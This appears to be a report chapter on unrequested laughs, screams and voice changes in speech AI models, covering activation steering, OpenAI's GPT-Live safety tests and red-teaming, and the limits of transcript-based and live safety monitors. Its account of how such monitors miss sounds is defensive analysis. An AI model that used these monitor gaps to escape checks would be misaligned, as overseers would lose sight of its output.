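ParaS2S shows that training can reduce one kind of unwanted expression, a tone that clashes with the user's. Yang and colleagues did not count unrequested laughs or gasps, so the paper does not show that training reduces them. Their judge uses a transcript and a description of the overall tone, and a short gasp might not appear in either.

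### Shifting a model's internal values

Activation steering changes how a model speaks without retraining it. As a speech model runs, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for emotional and for neutral speech, and subtract the neutral average from the emotional one. The result is a direction linked to the emotion, which they add to the activations while the model is speaking:

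new activations = old activations + strength × direction

In a made-up example with only two numbers, neutral speech averages (2, 5) and sad speech averages (1, 7), so the direction from neutral to sad is (−1, 2). At a strength of 0.5, the system would subtract 0.5 from the first number and add 1 to the second.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, applied this to text-to-speech models with directions for six emotions. They kept only the parts of each direction that most affected the emotion, then rescaled the activations to their original size. For one of the models, F5-TTS, similarity to recordings of the target emotion rose from 0.055 to 0.275, out of a maximum of 1. Word errors rose from 2.14% to 2.79%, and similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.66 to 0.64. For E2-TTS, speaker similarity fell further, from 0.64 to 0.59. These declines in quality are modest, but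 they were measured at a strength of 2, and at 3 the speech could become unintelligible.

The method can also remove an emotion, such as anger, by measuring how strongly the activations point in that emotion's direction and subtracting that part. When Xie and colleagues did this to F5-TTS with emotional reference recordings, the similarity of its speech to neutral recordings rose from 0.04 to 0.26. This is the steering result that comes closest to suppressing unwanted expression. But the researchers knew which emotion to remove, and they measured the tone of whole recordings rather than counting laughs or sobs.

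Steering worked less well in a model that holds conversations. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built directions for four emotions from recordings by ten speakers and added them to three of Moshi's 32 layers at every frame. Moshi then spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and a classifier estimated the emotion in each recording:

| Emotion requested | Probability of that emotion | Same measure for real recordings | Probability of "happy" | Word errors |
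|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.163 | 24.3% |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.448 | 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Happy | 0.481 | 0.633 | 0.481 | 61.8% |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.717 | 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Surprised | 0.136 | 0.458 | 0.463 | 71.5% |

Only sadness reached the level of real recordings. When Kuli steered towards anger or surprise, Moshi was more likely to sound happy, so steering can introduce an emotion that nobody requested. Steering also made the speech much less clear, although part of the baseline error came from the compressed version of Moshi that Kuli used. Four random directions of the same size had little effect on emotion or clarity, which shows that not just any disturbance would have done the same.

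The method may have failed because the directions for different emotions were too similar. Kuli built each direction twice, from separate groups of speakers, and compared them on a measure where 1 means identical. The two anger directions scored 0.65, only slightly more than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. All three lively emotions share a large component, perhaps energy or excitement. Removing half of it made Moshi's anger more recognisable (0.288, up from 0.184) and its words clearer, but made surprise worse.

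When Moshi generated its own replies instead of reading fixed sentences, anger and surprise again came out mostly as happiness. The word error rate rose from 10.7% to between 13.5% and 35.6%, depending on the emotion.

Kuli did not count nonverbal sounds. For the fixed sentences, recordings steered towards sadness contained about 3.6 seconds of voiced sound, compared with 2.0 without steering. The difference could come from slower speech, moans or extra syllables, so counting nonverbal sounds seems worthwhile. Steering might also reduce such sounds. A developer could build a direction from speech with and without laughter, and subtract it during a call. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Kuli tried this.

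## What testing before release and checks during a call can catch

The training methods described so far can't guarantee that a model will avoid unrequested sounds, so developers also test the finished system and check its output during live calls. OpenAI's GPT-Live system card, published on 8 July 2026, describes both precautions for ChatGPT's newer voice models. Its scores cover harmful content, such as dangerous replies about self-harm, but it includes no figure for how often GPT-Live laughs, gasps, screams or changes voice without a request.

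### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

OpenAI used two sets of spoken prompts. The first came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and OpenAI concentrated on cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally. For the second, it generated difficult requests from its safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech. Higher scores mean safer replies:

| Category | Real recordings: Advanced Voice Mode | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
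|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Some of the improvement on real recordings may come from how OpenAI chose them, because a test built around the old model's weak replies gives a new model an advantage. OpenAI warns that neither set shows how the models perform in ordinary use.

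OpenAI reported that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 for emotional reliance was not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of safe replies, the drop would have been significant in a standard comparison with more than about 270 prompts. The category therefore probably contained a few hundred prompts at most, far too few to reveal a sound that occurs in one call in 10,000.

It is less clear what OpenAI scored. For the real recordings, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. It is unclear whether GPT-Live received the recording or only the transcript, which would have left out any cough or road noise. It is also unclear whether the evaluator judged the sound of the reply or just its text. OpenAI's launch announcement calls the new tests "audio-native", and the synthetic prompts did reach the model as audio, but that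 describes the input, not how OpenAI scored the replies. In 2024, the company said it scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies unless a test required the audio.

Even an evaluator that received the audio would have been checking for unsafe content, such as illegal advice or personal data. A weather forecast interrupted by a scream contains neither, so it could pass in every category.

Red teamers inside and outside OpenAI also tried to provoke failures, first in a version without safety training and then in two further rounds. They tested the model itself, without the live safeguards. Their tests covered impersonation and "audio-specific perturbations", which may mean noise or distortion in the input. OpenAI reports no results for the perturbations, although they come closest to the conditions it had linked to voice imitation in GPT-4o. It does say that, by default, the model complied with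 OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation. That is encouraging after the "No!" recording, but a model that refuses to imitate someone on request could still slip into the user's voice by accident.

During a call, OpenAI's safeguards check what the user says and what the model generates. If they detect potentially unsafe content, they can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call. OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks process the sound or a transcript. An interruption can also be unsettling, as it was for the user whose Spanish stories kept stopping when a different voice mentioned ChatGPT's guidelines.

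Google names some faults in its models' audio but doesn't say how often they occur either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translation model's voices can be inconsistent and may shift after long pauses, and that background noise may introduce artefacts into its speech. Another version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that a voice may change gender. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a conversational voice model, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the limitations of Gemini 3 Pro. A company can't use these documents to compare how often OpenAI's and Google's voices make stray sounds.

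### Why a transcript can leave out a scream

A speech recogniser turns sound into words, so it usually leaves out a scream. If a voice sobs between "I'm" and "fine", the transcript will probably read "I'm fine". Recognisers can learn to omit such sounds from training transcripts that leave them out. Moshi's own text stream has a similar gap, because it may contain only padding while the voice screams. With a recogniser trained to write sound tags, like the one used for NV-Bench, a safety check could flag a "[scream]" in the middle of a recipe.

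A transcript can also contain output while the audio is silent. In *[BUG] Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio outputs control characters*, a developer reports a call from January 2026 in which the transcript contained control characters while the audio was silent for about 13 seconds. Google had not confirmed the report. A test that only checked whether the model had produced output would have counted that silence as a reply.

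Small transcription errors can make a safety judge that reads only text much less sensitive to harm. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 variants of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe one, and had several models rate each dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. They measured sensitivity by how far the average rating fell for the level of severity the judge detected least well. LLaMA, which read only text, scored 0.457 with exact transcripts but 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper, which got only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe think sensitivity fell because the harm often depends on a few words, which a small error can remove.

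Giving the judge audio doesn't reliably solve the problem. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.154 with audio alone and about 0.28 with a transcript, while MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone. In another test, Ivry and Watanabe reversed the audio in 160-millisecond pieces, which destroyed the words but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some judges still responded to how the speakers talked, but this did not always improve their ratings. The dialogues contained unsafe sentences, so the tests don't show whether these judges would detect a scream in harmless speech.

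### What 10,000 clean calls can show

Suppose a developer picks n calls at random from ordinary use, checks the audio of all of them and finds no unrequested sound. If the true share of calls with such a sound is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean test calls | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million calls |
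|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A test of 10,000 calls with no failures is still compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in 10 million calls. That figure is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. If the developer hears one failure in the test, the upper bound rises from 3 to about 4.7 failures per 10,000 calls.

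Listening to 10,000 five-minute calls would take one person more than 20 weeks at 40 hours a week. A detector could do it faster, but if it misses half of all unrequested sounds, 10,000 calls without an alarm only show that the rate is below about 6 in 10,000 calls.

OpenAI could have checked many more calls by searching the hidden replies that GPT-Live generated during its background trial before release, but it has not said that it did. Those conversations would not have been fully realistic, because the users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode rather than to GPT-Live.

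The risk for a whole call depends on the risk at each step. If r is the chance that an unrequested sound starts at any one frame, and a five-minute call has 3,750 frames as in Moshi, then

chance per call = 1 − (1 − r)³⁷⁵⁰

If the risk is one in a million per frame, the sound occurs in about one five-minute call in 267, as calculated earlier. A tester would need about 800 such calls for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. An hour-long call, with 45,000 frames, would have a 4.4% chance of containing it. To keep the rate below 3 in 10,000 five-minute calls, the risk per frame must stay below about 1 in 12.5 million.

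### When one request carries most of the risk

The cases of Emma and ChatGPT's repeated letters suggest that some frames are riskier than others, but the formula assumes that all are equally risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice never screams in ordinary calls, but one caller in 10,000 asks for a long row of identical letters, and half of those calls end in a scream. A random test of 10,000 calls would have a 61% chance of containing no scream, yet 10 million calls would produce about 500, all among the 1,000 callers who made the request. If testers made the same request in ten calls, they would have a 99.9% chance of hearing at least one scream.

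The 3/n bound can still hold for such a system if the test calls are a random sample of real use, but it stops applying when use changes. If a popular video made the request a hundred times more common, the same model would scream in about 50,000 of 10 million calls, or 50 in 10,000. The TikTok trend of May 2025 shows that people can suddenly start making a request that hardly anyone had made before.

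Testers can forecast some failures that a small test has not produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for text models that might reveal how to make dangerous chemicals. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, even if the model would usually give a harmless one. They then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rose as they added requests, and extended that trend to larger numbers of requests.

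In their method, the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a scream, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the second is two thirds of the first. Extending the pattern gives 3.1 and 2.0:

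| Riskiest request out of | Chance of a scream | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Assumed test result |
| 1,000 | 1% | Assumed test result |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Even forecasts this rough could help a developer judge whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands.

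The method would be harder to apply to screams. Jones and colleagues could mostly read the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, but countless sequences of audio tokens sound like a scream. A developer would instead have to run each request many times and count the screams, and measuring a 0.1% chance takes thousands of runs. The forecast also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, so it too would miss a new trend.

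### Waiting for more sound or stopping it early

Live checks can catch failures that nobody anticipated, but they have to work quickly. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, describes checks that run on the transcript of a reply and can cut the reply off. By default, they run after every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. OpenAI notes that the model usually writes the transcript faster than the voice speaks it, so a check can often stop a banned word before the user hears it. Assuming 15 characters a second, 100 characters is about seven seconds of speech. If a scream adds no text to the transcript, it doesn't count toward the next 100 characters, so even a long scream would not trigger the next check.

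An output classifier that processes the audio itself could detect a scream, but its developer has to choose how much audio it should receive before deciding. The first 80 milliseconds of a laugh may sound like the beginning of "hat". The difference is obvious after a second, but by then the user has heard a second of laughter unless the system delayed the audio.

The same choice affects checks on text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the safety of written replies sentence by sentence. On one of its benchmarks, it had detected 76.3% of unsafe replies after one sentence, 83.5% after two, 89.7% after four and 93.2% after six. It also wrongly flagged 7.9% of the safe replies at some point.

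Speech recognition also becomes less accurate when it has to keep up with live speech. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) explains that models trained on complete recordings often do worse when they have to write words before hearing what comes next. In *Oído* (2026), a small recogniser on a five-dollar chip got 3.43% of words wrong when it processed the whole clip first, and 4.86% and 6.14% in two modes that began while the speaker was still talking. In the more accurate of these two modes, users waited 4.1 to 11.1 seconds after the clip ended for the final text, compared with 7.2 to 22.4 seconds when it processed the whole clip first. A check that depends on a live transcript therefore inherits the transcript's errors and delay.

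Yu and colleagues reduce the delay with a buffer. The language model writes the next sentence while their system checks the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that if the check is slower than the model, then after the initial delay the text appears only as fast as the check runs. Readers may tolerate slow text, but speech that arrived too slowly would have gaps.

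A buffer is harder to use with a full-duplex voice. A turn-based model can generate an answer faster than the loudspeaker plays it, which gives a classifier time to check the audio, but a full-duplex model can't generate several seconds in advance because it has to respond to what the user is doing at that moment. If GPT-Live had to wait half a second for a classifier, every "mhmm" would arrive half a second late, perhaps in the middle of the user's next sentence. Without the buffer, the user would hear the first half-second of a scream before the classifier could stop it.

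One compromise would be to hold back only sounds that are suddenly much louder than the speech before them. Ordinary speech would then play without extra delay, and the system could fade out a scream near its start. This method would not help with a quiet gasp or a gradual change of voice, and it would delay an acted shout that the user had asked for.

### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier can make few mistakes and still raise mostly false alarms if the sound it looks for is very rare. In this example, the first four numbers are assumptions:

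| Quantity | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000,000 | Assumed |
| Calls with an unrequested scream | 300 | Assumed |
| Share of those calls in which the classifier raises an alarm | 99% | Assumed |
| Share of all other calls in which it raises an alarm | 0.1% | Assumed |
| Correct alarms | 297 | 300 × 0.99 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 9,999,700 × 0.001 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 2.9% | 297 / 10,297 |

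If every alarm ended the call, the system would wrongly disconnect about 10,000 people to cut short 297 screams. OpenAI reported a precision of 0.96 for GPT-4o's voice classifier, but that does not rule out such a result in daily use.

An error rate of 0.1% per call is also hard to achieve. A classifier that makes a separate judgement every second makes 300 in a five-minute call. If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 26% of clean calls would trigger at least one. Reducing that to 0.1% of calls would require a false-alarm chance of about 1 in 300,000 per judgement.

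People would also raise mostly false alarms if unsafe dialogues were rare. Five human raters in Ivry and Watanabe's study correctly identified 97.2% of unsafe dialogues, on average, but also marked 15.3% of safe ones as unsafe. Because the test set had 100 unsafe and 60 safe dialogues, about 91% of their alarms were correct. If only one dialogue in 10,000 were unsafe and the raters made errors at the same rates, fewer than one alarm in 1,500 would be correct.

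How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does next. Lowering the volume for a second would be a small nuisance, while ending a call with someone who is upset could do real harm. Developers can also have people review the alarms after the call to count how many screams the classifier found. Listening to ten seconds of each of the 10,297 alarms in the example would take about 29 hours. OpenAI says its monitoring of GPT-Live lets it measure how common a problem is, in connection with its safety policies. A similar count of unrequested sounds would give users the figure that the system card lacks. Reviewers should only listen to recordings that users have agreed to share.

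### What more predictable speech costs

Replaying known failures is the precaution that limits a voice's expressiveness least. When someone reports a groan, the developer saves the conversation as a test and runs it on every new version. OpenAI did something similar for harmful content when it built a test around Advanced Voice Mode's weak replies. Replaying the conversation doesn't change the voice, but retraining the model until the groan disappears may also suppress sounds that users like.

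Replaying a failure requires a record of it. By default, the software in OpenAI's guide does not store audio in its local history, and replies that the user interrupts have no final transcript. A developer who keeps these defaults may have nothing to replay. A single clean replay also proves little, because a fault that occurs in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of not appearing in it. The developer needs 29 clean runs to be 95% confident that the fault rate for that request is below 10%, and 299 to be 95% confident that it is below 1%.

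Limits on repetition have a larger downside, but only in certain activities. A system could refuse to say a letter 100 times, or break a long count into short batches, but it would then be worse at some counting games, pronunciation drills and songs with a repeated chorus. Limiting requests seems safer than applying a strong repetition penalty during speech, which could push the voice from an "A" towards a laugh. However, a limit on requests would protect only against the kinds of repetition the developer had thought of.

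Restricting the system to one preset voice makes unwanted changes of voice easier to prevent and detect. This is most limiting for storytelling, where users may want a different voice for each character, and for translation. Google DeepMind warns that Live Translate can get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession, which suggests that it is meant to use more than one. Using a single voice throughout would avoid unwanted changes, but listeners would find it harder to tell who was speaking. It would also not prevent a scream in the correct voice. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict the speaking style too, giving up shouting, whispering and perhaps laughter.

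Lowering the sampling temperature affects every sentence. In the invented example of the missed train, the lower temperature suppressed the laugh, but it also made a short pause half as likely and an audible breath about a fifth as likely. Speech without them may sound rushed or flat. A slightly lower temperature is easy to try, but a developer would need listening tests to find out whether it removes more unwanted sounds than useful ones.

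The largest change is to return to a cascaded system. Its written script makes an added sound easier to detect and trace, and the developer can choose a text-to-speech model with a plain reading style. However, OpenAI describes the replies of its own cascaded system as "slow and stilted", and the transcript loses the user's tone of voice. The ParaS2S results suggest that a separate tone detector could restore some of that information, though it would sometimes be wrong. These drawbacks could be acceptable for a bank's telephone line, where callers mainly want accurate information in a steady voice, but a storytelling app would lose much of what its users want. A text-to-speech engine can also still add sounds, as Alexa's did when it groaned between numbers while counting.
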